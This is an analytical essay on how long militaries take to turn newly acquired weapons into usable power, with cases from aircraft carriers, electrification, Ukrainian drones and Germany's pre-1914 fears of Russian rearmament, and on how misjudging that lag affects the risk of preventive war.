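# How Fast Rivals Turn New Weapons into Military Power, and How Misjudging It Affects the Risk of War

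## From possessing a weapon to being able to fight with it

A state that builds or buys a new weapon gains little military power from it at first. It still has to obtain the weapon in numbers, train people to use and repair it, decide how to fight with it, and connect it to the rest of its forces. *Acquisition* is the moment when a state first has a working example of the weapon, and *integration* is the work that follows. The *integration lag*, the time between acquisition and usable military power, can last months, years or decades.

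Rivals have to guess, often years ahead, how long the integration lag will last, and they decide from that guess whether to build up their own forces, negotiate, attack or do nothing. A government that expects its rival to be far stronger in three years has a reason to fight now that it would not have if it expected the same change to take fifteen. Political scientists call a change in each side's chance of winning a war a *power shift*, and an estimate of the integration lag is largely an estimate of how fast that shift will come.

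### One fighter aircraft, from first flight to usable force

Suppose the prototype of a new fighter aircraft flies in year 0 and newspapers print photographs of it. The state has now acquired the weapon by the definition above, but it has only one aircraft, which a test pilot can fly in good weather near the factory.

The factory must then move from building the fighter by hand to producing it at a steady rate. Suppose it has delivered 120 by year 5. Pilots have to convert from the older type, under instructors who had to learn the new one first, and mechanics have to learn an unfamiliar engine. Spare parts have to reach the right airfield, because a fighter waiting for a pump is counted in the fleet but cannot fly. The air force also needs doctrine, which sets out what the aircraft is for and how units should use it. Without new doctrine, it will fly the new fighter the way it flew the old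 one. It then needs command links, which are the radars, radios and controllers that direct a pilot towards an enemy he cannot see. Finally, whole units have to practise all of this together, at night and against an opponent who is trying to beat them, and then fix the problems the exercises reveal.

During this process, the air force will declare an *initial operational capability*, the date when a first unit can use the new system in its intended role. One squadron may meet that standard while most of the other aircraft still lack crews.

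The scarcest resource limits how many weapons a state can use in combat. Suppose a state has 120 fighters, of which 72 are fit to fly on a given morning. It has 90 pilots who can fly them, but only 30 of them have practised with the radar controllers. For any mission that depends on the controllers, the state can use only 30 fighters. If the factory delivers another 40, the state can still use only 30, though an observer counting aircraft on satellite photographs will report that the force has grown by a third.

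The numbers are invented, but the gap between having weapons and being able to fight with them is real. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla 1999), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Army, uses Iraq as its example. In 1990 Iraq had tanks, self-propelled artillery, attack helicopters and night-vision equipment, and many observers expected the allied forces to suffer heavy losses in a ground war. But Iraq's army fought far worse than its equipment had led them to expect. It was weak in doctrine, tactics, intelligence support and maintenance, and it lacked training in night fighting, which made its night-vision equipment less useful than it appeared. The same weaknesses had already been visible in Iraq's eight-year war with Iran.

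*Double or Nothing?* (Montgomery 2020) divides the process into three steps: acquiring an invention, adopting it, and transforming a military around it. A state can stall at any step, and Montgomery finds different obstacles at each. Libya bought parts for uranium centrifuges from Pakistan but did little more than unpack them. South Africa built nuclear weapons but never integrated them into its armed forces in any significant way. Rich, experienced militaries have trouble too. The American F-35 fighter is designed to share data with other aircraft and command centres, so a buyer needs a set of other systems to get its full value. Montgomery noted that the F-22, an older fighter in the same air force, still could not send it information. Much depends on *adoption capacity*, the money and organisational ability a military needs to take up an innovation. Montgomery thinks a state's pace depends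 more on how it adopts a technology than on how it acquired it.

### What an outsider can observe

Foreign analysts can see some of this well. Test flights and missile launches are hard to hide, satellites can photograph factories, and large purchases leave a trail of contracts and shipments. States hold parades for foreigners to see. But analysts mostly have to infer training, reliability and coordination. They may learn that an exercise took place without learning whether its outcome was scripted.

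Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, called tabulating men and weapons an "evasion" of the problem, because a table leaves out how one country's forces would fare against another's in a particular place and at the end of a particular supply line. His example was 1940, when Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that were about equal to its own in size and equipment. He also found more elaborate calculations unsatisfactory because they tended to assume that both sides would handle their forces equally well.

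The weapons a state displays are also not a representative sample of what it has. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu) describes how states such as China and Russia choose which advanced capabilities to reveal, partly to make rivals revise their assessments. A new missile in a parade is therefore evidence both that the missile exists and that the state wanted it to be seen.

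Isaacson and colleagues suggest that analysts look for signs of integration by following exercises, deployments and doctrinal writings, and by asking whether a military has senior officers who champion the new methods and career paths for reformers. The list is sensible, but they drew it from three cases of successful innovation, so it doesn't show how often the same signs precede failure. Marshall had already found doctrinal writings a poor guide to the Soviet Union. Soviet military journals were stagnant in Stalin's last years, while the state was starting its atomic and missile programmes. After his death the journals filled with debate, but the forces changed little.

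Most of a military's budget in any year goes to programmes begun in earlier years, so the near future is fairly predictable. But Marshall argued that forecasting more than four or five years ahead requires understanding how a foreign military bureaucracy makes decisions, and he did not think anyone understood this. Many new weapons take longer than that to integrate.

### "Could have by" and "will probably have by"

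An analyst who assumes the shortest plausible time for every stage in the imaginary fighter example might arrive at year 5. This is a worst-case estimate, so the analyst should say that the rival *could have* a usable force by year 5. A best estimate is the date the analyst thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. If that date is year 8, the analyst can say that the rival *will probably have* a usable force by some date after year 8.

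A military may be unlikely to become able to fight with a new weapon on schedule, even if each stage of the work is likely to finish on time. Suppose there are six stages, each with an 80 per cent chance of finishing on schedule. If they are independent, the chance that all six do is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. In practice, delays often share a cause, such as bad management, which raises the figure somewhat, but at least one delay may still be more likely than none.

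Worst-case estimates are useful for decisions such as how many air-defence missiles to buy, where the buyer wants a margin of safety. Marshall observed that planners' estimates of what they need routinely contain such a margin. The estimates become a problem when someone passes on a worst-case date without labelling it as one, and a minister or journalist takes it for a forecast.

Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, gives an example from public opinion. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US administration raised the possibility that Iraq had a programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. By the time of the invasion, most Americans believed that Iraq already possessed them. Stigler also recalls President Kennedy's prediction that there would be ten to twenty nuclear states by 1964, which did not come true. It is harder to hold anyone to a claim that something could happen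 than to a definite prediction with a date, because the claim is not disproved if the event does not occur.

Probabilistic forecasts are also hard to check. The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *War and Misperception* (1988) that an analyst who gives an event a nine-in-ten chance may still have been right if it does not happen. He adds that only a war can settle what the military balance was. Testing probability estimates takes many cases, and each rivalry provides very few.

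### Two errors and what they cost

One error is to assume that a rival can fight with a weapon as soon as it has acquired it. A government that makes this error will arm against a force that does not yet exist. It may think that it risks only wasted money. Jervis reports that the American official Richard Perle argued on these grounds that the United States should build up when in doubt about Soviet intentions. Jervis disagrees, because leaders are bad at seeing how threatening their own precautions look to the other side. The rival may arm in reply. Marshall also noticed that militaries tend to respond in kind, for example by building bombers to answer bombers, so a government that overestimates a rival's force can lead that rival to build a real one.

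The most serious result of this error is a needless *preventive war*, which a state begins to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A *preemptive war* is one that a state begins because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the usual example of preemption, and its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example of a preventive strike. International lawyers have traditionally accepted preemption as self-defence and rejected prevention. People still confuse the two terms. In 2002 the US government used "preemptive" for attacks on threats that were not yet imminent, and the strategist Colin Gray distinguished the terms sharply in response to such confusion. Estimates of the integration lag bear mainly on preventive war, because a government that expects an attack this week needs to know what its enemy can use today far more than how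 good the enemy's new fighter will be in year 8.

The opposite error is to assume that a rival will stay slow at learning to fight with new weapons. A government that makes this error prepares its defences too late, plans for the enemy as it used to be, and may confidently enter a war it would otherwise have avoided. Jervis writes that few people in 1940 expected Germany's fast armoured offensive to defeat France.

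A government can weigh the two errors by comparing their expected losses. Let N be the loss from reacting when the rival is slow, U the loss from being unprepared when the rival is fast, and p the probability that the rival is fast. Reacting is worthwhile when pU is greater than (1 − p)N, or equivalently when p exceeds N/(N + U). If being unprepared would do nine times as much harm as reacting needlessly, any probability above 10 per cent justifies reacting. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis makes a comparison of this form about judgments of hostility and concludes that leaders who lean towards suspicion would not necessarily gain by correcting themselves. But N depends on the reaction. It is small for a few more radars, but for a preventive war it includes the harm done by the war itself, so a probability that justifies the radars can be far too low to justify the war.

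Even an accurate estimate of the lag does not guarantee peace. When a rival has an alarming new weapon but will not be able to fight with it for a long time, a cautious government can wait, but a determined attacker can strike before the rival is ready. Jervis thinks a state is especially likely to strike when it believes that it can win now, that a settlement is unlikely and that its military position will get worse. He suspects that these beliefs reinforce one another, because leaders who see nothing to gain by waiting have a motive to persuade themselves that they would win today.

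### Why estimates lean

There are several explanations for the tendency to overestimate. The simplest is caution, because an official whose warning proves needless suffers less than one who failed to warn. Stigler points out that no president wants to explain after an attack why he had some indication of it and waited, while nobody makes headlines for preventing a war through calm assessment.

Budgets push estimates in the same direction, because an air force that wants a new fighter benefits from an early estimate of when its rival's will be ready. Jervis argued that even the CIA, which had no weapons programs to promote, had grown attached to a picture of the world in which its own methods were indispensable. Secrecy leaves gaps in the evidence, which analysts fill with assumptions shaped by caution and interest. If a rival shows its aircraft but hides its training, the cautious assumption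 is that the training is good.

A less obvious explanation, which Jervis proposed, is that people know the muddle inside their own government but see only the finished product of another, so they think the other is more centralised and disciplined than it is. Marshall saw something similar in a RAND planning game in which players designed the forces of two opposing sides. The players scrapped obsolete equipment too quickly. They also spent a larger share of the money on developing and buying weapons than real militaries do, and a smaller share on operations, maintenance and manpower. Integrating a new weapon depends heavily on those underfunded areas, so people who imagine a rival's forces in this way will leave out most of the lag.

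Contempt leads observers to underestimate a rival. An observer who expects incompetence will read every gap in the evidence as incompetence, and Jervis thought that expectations shape what people see more than wishes do. Observers also underestimate rivals when they treat their own slow path as the only one. A military that took fifteen years to field a system may look for the same milestones abroad and relax when it does not find them, though the rival may skip some. Montgomery recalls that soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War taped commercial satellite-navigation sets to their dashboards without a programme for doing so. A rival may also want to use its forces differently. Isaacson and colleagues point to the North Vietnamese army, which used familiar infantry tactics skilfully enough to blunt American airpower and armour. They warn that analysts who do not understand an opponent's strategy will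 assume he will do what they expect.

It is an open question whether governments more often overestimate or underestimate how quickly a rival will integrate a new weapon. Jervis judged in 1968, and again twenty years later, that states overestimate one another's hostility more often than they underestimate it. But a government that misjudges a rival's aims may still judge correctly how fast it can integrate a weapon. Jervis also offered his claim as a hypothesis with historical illustrations, and he conceded that scholars study conflicts more than quiet relationships, so they largely miss the cases in which states judged each other accurately.

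### Arms-race stability

"Arms race" has no agreed definition, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, but *arms-race stability* is easier to define. It means that neither side gains by a sudden build-up or by striking before the other's build-up is complete. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where it is paired with crisis stability, which means that neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, treats the two as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a disarming attack can fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years.

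*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) calculates how many arms two states must each hold before building one more unit would no longer let either win by attacking. In its simplest model, each state decides in each period whether to build one unit and then, after seeing what the other built, whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times the defender's arms. Suppose both hold *a* units and only one builds another. It still cannot win if *a* + 1 is less than m × *a*, or equivalently if *a* is greater than 1/(m − 1). If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, both states can stop at one unit. If it needs one and a half times, they stop at three, and if it needs 1.1 times, they stop at eleven. In a fuller version of the model, the states may instead fight at the outset because building up to a stable level would cost more than it is worth.

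The stable level also rises with the amount a state can build before the other reacts. If that amount is three units and m is 1.5, the same inequality gives seven units instead of three. In Fearon's model, weapons count as soon as a state builds them, so there is no integration lag. Adding a lag would have much the same effect as better monitoring. If crews need two years of training after new fighters leave the factory, a rival that sees the fighters leave has two years to respond and can safely hold fewer of its own. A rival that believes the fighters are ready on delivery has to keep the larger force.

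## How long militaries have taken: carriers, electricity and drones

The three leading carrier navies of the Second World War took about twenty years to go from a first aircraft carrier to a major victory won with carriers. Electricity took about forty years to spread through the most advanced armed forces, and longer by some measures. Ukraine, under invasion, took about three years to build an industry that makes millions of drones a year. A government would learn very little about a rival from an average of such figures, so it has to work out which of these histories the rival's new weapon resembles.

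### Aircraft carriers and adoption capacity

Britain commissioned HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, in 1918. The United States and Japan commissioned their first carriers, the Langley and the Hōshō, in 1922. Most admirals then expected aircraft to scout for battleships and help aim their guns.

Britain had its first major carrier success in November 1940, 22 years after Argus, when 21 biplanes from one carrier put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. Japan sent six carriers against Pearl Harbor 19 years after Hōshō. American carrier aircraft sank four Japanese carriers at Midway 20 years after Langley.

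Those dates partly reflect when war came, since no navy could win a carrier battle in peacetime. The American lag was much shorter if exercises count, because in January 1929, seven years after Langley entered service, the carrier Saratoga left the battle fleet and launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal. But at Midway American squadrons still reached the enemy separately, some without fighter cover, and the US Navy did not learn to run several carriers as one formation until 1943. The American lag was therefore between 7 and 21 years, depending on what a navy must be able to do before its carriers count as usable.

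Britain lost its early lead even though its aircraft technology was among the most advanced. In *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), the defence analyst Paul Scharre blames cultural and bureaucratic obstacles, above all the decision to give naval aviation to the Royal Air Force. The RAF took over the navy's aircraft in 1918, and the navy regained full control of them only in 1939.

This history fits the adoption-capacity theory that the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz looks first at an innovation's financial intensity, or the cost of adopting it, which depends on the unit price and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. He then looks at how much a military must change its recruiting, training and operations, and whether it has the organisational capital to do so. He judges that capital by how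 much the military experiments, how old it is, and how it defines its main task. A navy that sees its job as controlling the sea can give up battleships more easily than one that sees its job as fighting with them.

If an innovation is expensive but fits easily into existing units, rich states copy it soon and the pioneer's advantage fades. If it also requires major reorganisation, fewer states follow and the advantage lasts longer. States that can't adopt it look for allies or countermeasures instead. Carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation. Suicide terrorism, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little, but groups with settled ways of operating found it hard to adopt.

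Later navies could learn from the carrier warfare of 1941 to 1945, but the time they took to make their own carriers effective still varied widely. India commissioned a British-built carrier in 1961 and used it effectively ten years later, against ports in East Pakistan with weak air defences. The Soviet carrier Admiral Kuznetsov entered service around the beginning of 1991 and launched its first combat missions in 2016, off Syria, where it lost two aircraft within a month because of trouble with the cables that stop landing jets. A Chinese company bought an unfinished Soviet hull in 1998, and China commissioned it as the Liaoning in 2012 and declared it ready for combat in 2016. China therefore took four years from commissioning the ship, or eighteen from the purchase of the hull. No Chinese carrier has fought, so the end date rests on China's own declaration.

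Adoption-capacity theory explains these outcomes better than it would have predicted them. An observer in 1922 could easily have expected Britain to lead in carrier aviation, since it had the first carrier and the most wartime experience of flying from ships. Horowitz's indicators might have raised doubts about that forecast, but they don't show how many years adoption would take.

### Electricity, which had no single date of arrival

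A carrier has a fairly narrow set of uses. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studies *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving and have uses across many activities. Their full benefits come only when other technologies and work habits change around them.

The electrification of factories shows why this takes so long. An owner who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and the owner could rearrange the whole plant. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of installed power in American manufacturing in 1899. Their share was 55 per cent in 1919, and the main effect on productivity came in the 1920s.

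Ding and Dafoe apply this pattern to armed forces by treating branches and units the way economists treat industries. They expect the effects to be broad, because militaries used electricity for searchlights, telephones, gun-firing circuits, submarine motors and the interception of enemy signals. They also expect some effects to be indirect, through the factories that supply the military. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories, running on cheap electric power, were producing 30,000 a year. Finally, they expect the largest effects to come late, and they offer dates for this.

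| Technology | First in military hands | In wide use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) | about 20 |
| Electric firing of British naval guns | early 1870s | 1914 (half the battle fleet) | about 40 |
| Submarines, for comparison | 1900 | 1913 (all leading navies) | 13 |

Ding and Dafoe use the submarine as an example of a narrower technology that spread quickly. But naval radio took only a year longer, so a single use of electricity was not necessarily slower to arrive than a single new weapon. Electricity's spread from one use to the next took much longer. Ding and Dafoe lengthen that spread by counting the electrically powered miniguns of the Vietnam War as the army's late adoption of electric firing, but the minigun is better described as a new weapon than as a late version of naval gunnery.

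Much of the delay came from officers' resistance and a shortage of skilled people. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor who championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. Officers and sailors who became good with electricity tended to leave for civilian jobs. Britain created a corps of electrical and mechanical engineers for its army in 1942, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 members.

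Ding and Dafoe also argue that a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. They test this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. It had good electric mines, and in 1904 it was the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own. In 1914 one of the two Russian armies at Tannenberg had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans read Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

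Russia may have lagged because it was poor or badly run, so Ding and Dafoe check whether it was as far behind in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. This suggests that general backwardness doesn't fully explain the lag. The evidence is limited, though, because Russian submarines depended on German engines and the comparison covers only two countries and two technologies. Still, the Russian case shows that a state can lead in one use of a technology and remain far behind in most others. A foreign analyst who had seen Russia jam Japanese radio in 1904 would have learned little about how its armies would communicate ten years later.

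Ding and Dafoe apply the pattern to AI, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s. They say that, on electricity's timetable, the build-up could last until around the 2050s, or about forty years. But they also date the end of electricity's military transformation to the Second World War, some seventy years after the first practical dynamos, and a wait that long would run into the 2080s. A single historical case isn't enough to forecast the decade. They also mention evidence that economies have been getting quicker at profiting from new general-purpose technologies, which would bring the date forward. Unlike electricity, AI can write software and help redesign procedures, so it may speed up some of the adaptation that made electricity slow.

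Early use in combat doesn't show how quickly a technology will spread through armed forces. Scharre reports that American forces used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to prioritise targets in the war against Iran in early 2026. But navies also used radio in combat in 1904, long before most units of most armed forces had it.

### Why complex weapons are slow

The best current figures for a large, rich military come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put the average time for a major American programme to deliver a first capability at just over twelve years. That figure appears to cover only the 17 programmes that had yet to deliver, which were expected to take 149 months on average. The 43 programmes that had already declared initial operational capability took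 an average of 132 months, or eleven years. GAO expects the twelve-year average to rise because it leaves out six programmes that had no new date after long delays.

GAO's twelve-year figure runs from the start of a programme, often years before a working example exists, to the point when the first unit is ready, so it does not quite measure the integration lag. It is best read as the peacetime pace of a system that develops a weapon one stage at a time, to requirements that officials set years earlier.

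GAO's findings also give reason to doubt official dates. In the previous year, two of the programmes it examined closely had delayed their date for a first capability by about a year or more. Eight others had postponed the tests or production decisions that come before that date without changing the date itself. A rival who believed the published schedules would expect many American weapons too early. The Pentagon's faster route for prototyping and fielding, which is meant to take five years, has not solved the problem. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies.

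*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) explains why weapons of this kind are also hard to copy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software code, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Problems multiply faster than parts, because any part may interfere with another. Among 300 parts there are about 45,000 possible pairs, and among 300,000 there are about 45 billion. In most pairs the two parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Small errors can also matter, even a tenth of a millimetre in a jet engine.

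Gilli and Gilli say that a country can copy a weapon only if its industry is already capable of such work and the inventor's know-how can travel. Both conditions held before 1914. Germany quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship, and Japan, whose fleet in 1905 was mostly British-made, commissioned two battleships in 1912–13 that were larger and faster than their British counterparts. Today much of the know-how is *tacit*, meaning that engineers and organisations have learned it through practice and can't fully write it down, so stealing the blueprints isn't enough to obtain it. Gilli and Gilli found that China struggled to match the American F-22 despite the advantages of globalisation and cyber espionage.

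Gilli and Gilli's study of China stops in 2018. By most outside estimates, China has since built hundreds of its J-20 stealth fighters, so the barrier slowed China but didn't stop it. They also measured how long it takes to acquire a comparable weapon, not how long it takes to learn to fight with it. Complexity makes that learning take longer too, because every added system needs people who can maintain it, fix its software and train others to use it.

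### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones don't need such an elaborate industry. Most use technology from the hobby market, and the cheapest cost a few hundred dollars. Ukraine entered the full-scale war in 2022 with a Soviet-era arms industry that suffered from corruption and inertia. Three years later it had a competitive industry for unmanned systems, according to *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS that drew on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials, entrepreneurs and soldiers. Scharre puts Ukraine's output at four million drones a year. In January 2026 a Ukrainian deputy defence minister announced a plan to make more than seven million that year, according to an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

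Counting drones has the same weakness as counting tanks, but there is evidence that these drones work. Bronk's *America's Drone Delusion* (December 2025) attributes up to 70 per cent of casualties on some parts of the front to small drones. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* (2026) gives a figure of up to 90 per cent of Russian casualties. Both figures are upper limits and they measure different things, so they don't show a rise from 70 to 90 per cent. Scharre says only that drones have replaced artillery as the cause of most Russian casualties.

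Russia and Ukraine have each kept changing their drones because the other kept finding ways to defeat them. Most small drones need a radio link to a pilot, so both armies learned to jam the link. Russia introduced drones controlled through a hair-thin optical fibre that trails behind them for miles, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Many Ukrainian drones can now steer themselves over the last few hundred metres if the link fails. Others fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by comparing images from their cameras with stored satellite images. At sea, Ukraine first used explosive boats to ram Russian warships and later built boats that have shot down fighter jets.

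The armies also reorganised. Ukraine made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. Drones monitor a zone about twenty miles deep day and night, and massed troops are easy targets, so soldiers near the front now shelter in small groups. Ukrainian units use ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. According to Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute, the contest has moved from individual machines to a battle that algorithms direct at machine speed. This describes the most advanced units better than the average one, since Scharre notes that most drones still have a remote pilot or only simple automation.

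Reliable figures for how long a typical redesign takes are hard to find. But the large changes all happened in less than five years, as a neglected industry moved to mass production and drones went from radio control to fibre-optic control and partial autonomy. At GAO's average pace, a major American programme that began on the day of the invasion would deliver its first capability in 2034.

### Why the United States was slower with cheap drones

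Scharre calculates that the American economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's. Yet as of June 2026, the US Army was acquiring only 50,000 drones, about one-eightieth of the number Ukraine made in a year. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced hundreds.

Supply is part of the explanation. The Chinese company DJI dominates the hobby drone market, which small military drones draw on. The Pentagon does not want to depend on China, its main competitor, so it buys much more expensive American drones, many of which still contain Chinese parts. American arms makers have also spent decades perfecting small numbers of costly machines, so they have little practice in making anything cheaply, in bulk and at short notice.

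The remaining causes of delay lie inside the military. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, interviewed American and Ukrainian experts and sorted the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Some of these are waste, but testing and oversight are meant to stop a military from buying weapons that fail or kill the wrong people, and a country that isn't fighting for survival has good reason to keep them. More money would remove few of the eight, which helps explain why the United States was slower than Ukraine despite being richer.

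The United States also had less need for short-range drones. A quadcopter that flies a few miles is very useful on a static front in eastern Ukraine but nearly useless across the Taiwan Strait, which is about a hundred miles wide. Some of the gap between the two countries therefore reflects the different wars they are fighting or preparing for, and an analyst who attributed all of it to incompetence would underestimate the American military.

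The war with Iran weakened that defence. Iran launched more than 4,400 drones in 39 days, and the United States used up roughly half of its Patriot interceptors. Each interceptor costs about $4 million, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs $35,000 or less. The Pentagon now has cheaper interceptors, including one at about $15,000, and has committed over $1 billion to producing 340,000 drones by 2027. The army wants at least a million by 2028. GAO's findings are a reason to treat these planned dates with caution.

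The pace at which a military adopts equipment can change suddenly. The Pentagon took years to respond properly to roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2007 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, made armoured vehicles a priority, and the military fielded 10,000 of them in about eighteen months. Anyone projecting the earlier pace forward would have badly underestimated how fast they would arrive. But Gates could not have obtained a new stealth fighter the same way, because the armoured vehicles were heavy trucks, which manufacturers already knew how to build and soldiers already knew how to drive.

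### Does digital technology spread too fast for complexity to matter?

Gilli and Gilli's argument seems to conflict with what happened in Ukraine, and with the view that commercial digital technology evens out the differences between militaries. Horowitz has suggested one possible future in which military AI stays close to civilian AI and therefore spreads quickly, narrowing the gap between the United States and other countries. Scharre goes further, citing an October 2025 estimate that the best downloadable AI models were about three months behind the leading ones, and he expects every military to have access to such tools.

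Militaries can also avoid the difficulty of producing a weapon by buying it. A 2019 article in The Diplomat responding to Gilli and Gilli pointed out that they say little about the arms trade, and that anti-proliferation treaties exist because technical barriers alone don't keep weapons from spreading. Sudan's civil war supports the objection, because both sides have used military drones that neither could have designed. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) describes how the army obtained drones from Egypt, Turkey and Iran, and how its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, then got Chinese ones through the United Arab Emirates. Feldstein credits the drones with helping the army retake the capital and the Rapid Support Forces take the city of El Fasher.

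Most of the disagreement disappears once acquisition and integration are treated separately. Downloading a model or importing a drone shortens the time to acquisition, sometimes to days, but does little to speed up changes in training, doctrine or command. Scharre himself writes that AI spreads faster than militaries can integrate it. If he is right, rivals will often have similar tools at about the same time, and the difference between rivals will come from how long each takes to integrate them. Opponents have had similar technology before. Scharre cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, in which the opponents' military technology differed in age by less than three years on average.

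Gilli and Gilli are most convincing on machines such as fighters and submarines, whose thousands of precise parts have to work together or the crew may die. The case for fast spread is strongest for software and for cheap hardware built from civilian parts. Many future weapons will combine both kinds of technology. A military can easily buy a swarm of simple drones, but it then faces a complex integration problem like those of fighters and submarines, because it has to make thousands of drones coordinate under jamming and teach commanders to direct a swarm instead of a single aircraft.

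### What shortens the lag

Militaries can adopt cheap weapons sooner partly because they are easier to experiment with. A unit can lose fifty cheap drones while learning what works, and an army can give a new design to one brigade before anyone has approved it for the rest. Nobody experiments that way with a $300 million aircraft. A new weapon also arrives sooner when it doesn't threaten anyone's position. Ship captains resisted radio because it undermined their independence, whereas armoured trucks built to withstand roadside bombs didn't require anyone to give up authority.

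Civilian skills matter as much, and they explain how a technology that took decades to develop can produce a new weapon within a few years. British scientists first showed in February 1935 that radio waves could detect an aircraft, and by the summer of 1940 Britain was using radar to direct its fighters in battle. The underlying physics dated from 1888, but by 1935 Britain also had radio engineers, an electronics industry and a national telephone network to carry radar reports. It therefore needed only about five years to build a system that would have been impossible in 1900. Later uses of a general-purpose technology can come much faster than early ones, so an analyst who assumes they all take forty years will expect some of them too late.

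Militaries adopt new weapons faster in wartime mainly because they quickly learn what works. Ukrainian drone makers can learn from soldiers whether last month's version got through. War also makes leaders willing to waive rules and to accept failures that would end careers in peacetime. The threat of war alone can be enough to speed adoption, as when Britain built its radar chain before the Second World War. But urgency can't make up for a lack of manufacturing capacity. When war cut Russia off from foreign electrical equipment in 1914, Russian industry could not make the missing parts, even with help from the government's war industry committee.

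War can also undo completed integration. A fully trained and equipped drone unit may lose most of its value when the enemy fields a better jammer. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, uses the term Red Queen effect for this kind of contest, in which each side has to keep changing just to hold its position. For weapons like these, analysts need to estimate how long a rival's capability will last as well as when it will be ready.

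## Germany and Russia's rearmament, 1912–1914

In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, believed that Germany still had some chance of winning a war against Russia and France, but that in two or three years it would have none. Russia was enlarging its army and planning railways to move it to the German border faster. The General Staff expected this work to be complete around 1916 or 1917. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914, and historians still disagree about how much the fear of Russia's growing strength influenced that decision.

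New weapons played little part in this fear. Stevenson (2016) estimates in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* that equipment took less than a quarter of continental army budgets before the war. The powers competed mainly in how many trained men they had and how fast they could mobilise them. Russia already had rifles, field guns and trains. The Germans feared that it would soon be able to use more of them at shorter notice, so their estimate was almost entirely about integration.

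### Russia's programme and Germany's war plan

After Japan defeated Russia in 1904–05, the Russian army posed no threat in central Europe for several years. Four poor harvests drained the budget, the navy took half the money for new equipment, and the government moved infantry divisions into the interior to deal with peasant unrest. Good harvests returned after 1909. In 1910 Russia reorganised its army to mobilise faster. Stevenson regards this as the most likely starting point of the land arms race, although Russia's war plan was still cautious then. In 1912 Russia adopted a plan to invade Germany and Austria-Hungary at the same time. Germany passed army laws in 1912 and 1913, and France lengthened its military service from two years to three.

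Russia then took two steps directly relevant to the date Moltke feared. In December 1913 it agreed with France to build railways in Russian Poland, partly funded by French loans. The new lines were meant to let Russia move its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. The second step was the Great Programme, which would add half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917, according to Mental Floss' *The Arms Race Shifts into High Gear*. Russia's legislature gave the programme final approval on 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo.

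The railways mattered so much because Germany planned to defeat France before most of the Russian army had assembled. It expected to fight both countries together, so it intended to send most of its army through Belgium into France, win in about six weeks, and then turn east. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Moltke cancelled the plan for a main deployment in the east in 1913, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without first attacking France.

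This made the German plan unusually sensitive to the speed of Russian rail transport, and even a moderate improvement could ruin it. For example, if the last Russian divisions were due at the front on day 40, travelling 30 per cent faster would bring them there around day 30, while most of the German army was still in France.

### What the German leaders said

Moltke made the first known demand for war in this period in December 1912, when Emperor Wilhelm II met with his military chiefs during a Balkan crisis. He said that he wanted war, and the sooner the better. *Der „Kriegsrat“ (Dezember 1912)* records that Müller, the head of the emperor's naval cabinet, complained in his diary that Moltke did not draw the obvious conclusion, which was to present Russia or France with an ultimatum. Müller thought the meeting had achieved almost nothing.

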